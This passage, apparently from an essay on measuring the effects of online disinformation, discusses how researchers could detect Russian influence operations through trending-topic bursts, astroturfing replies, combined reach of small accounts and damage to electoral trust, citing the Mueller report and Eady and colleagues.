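When politicians or their staff repeat a post in public, their words can be compared with the original. A shared mistake is especially good evidence, like the misattributed passage about Benghazi that Trump read out, although it didn't identify the source. Other contacts leave no public trace. According to the report by Robert Mueller, the special counsel who investigated Russian interference in the 2016 election, employees of the Internet Research Agency posed as Americans and asked members of Trump's campaign for help with rallies (Hendrix summarises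 the findings). Outsiders learned this from an investigation with legal powers, and a researcher with only Twitter data could not have found it.

An operation can also try to get a phrase onto a platform's list of trending topics by having hundreds of accounts post it at once, even if nobody retweets the posts. This would leave a burst of posts just before the phrase appeared on the list, a large share of them from the operation's accounts. An archived copy of the list would show when and where the phrase appeared. If ordinary users began posting the phrase only after it was listed, the operation probably helped to spread it, unless a news event had prompted both groups to post.

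Bots may also engage in astroturfing, which *Responses to digital disinformation as part of hybrid threats*, a review of research on disinformation, defines as creating a false impression that an opinion has widespread support. Five retweets can hardly create that impression, but hundreds of hostile replies under a politician's posts might, even if nobody retweets them. A reader might then keep quiet or assume that the politician is losing. To detect this, researchers would have to ask people what they think others believe, not just what they believe themselves. In an experiment, they could show people the same post with different numbers of likes or replies.

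Many small accounts may together reach a large audience, even if each ranks near the bottom. Checking this requires the accounts' combined reach, not their combined views. Researchers have tested this route better than the others, since Eady and colleagues added up posts from all the known Russian accounts. In that campaign, 1% of the accounts supplied 89% of the Russian posts in respondents' feeds, so the small accounts contributed little. Another operation could spread its audience more evenly.

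A campaign can also have an effect because people believe it worked. Eady and colleagues suggest that the Russian campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had succeeded, and so damaging their trust in elections. Surveys from before and after news of the campaign broke could show a fall in trust, but it would be hard to separate the campaign's effect from that of the politicians and journalists who discussed it. The number of retweets the accounts received in 2016 would not indicate the size of this effect, because most Americans heard about the accounts only after the election.
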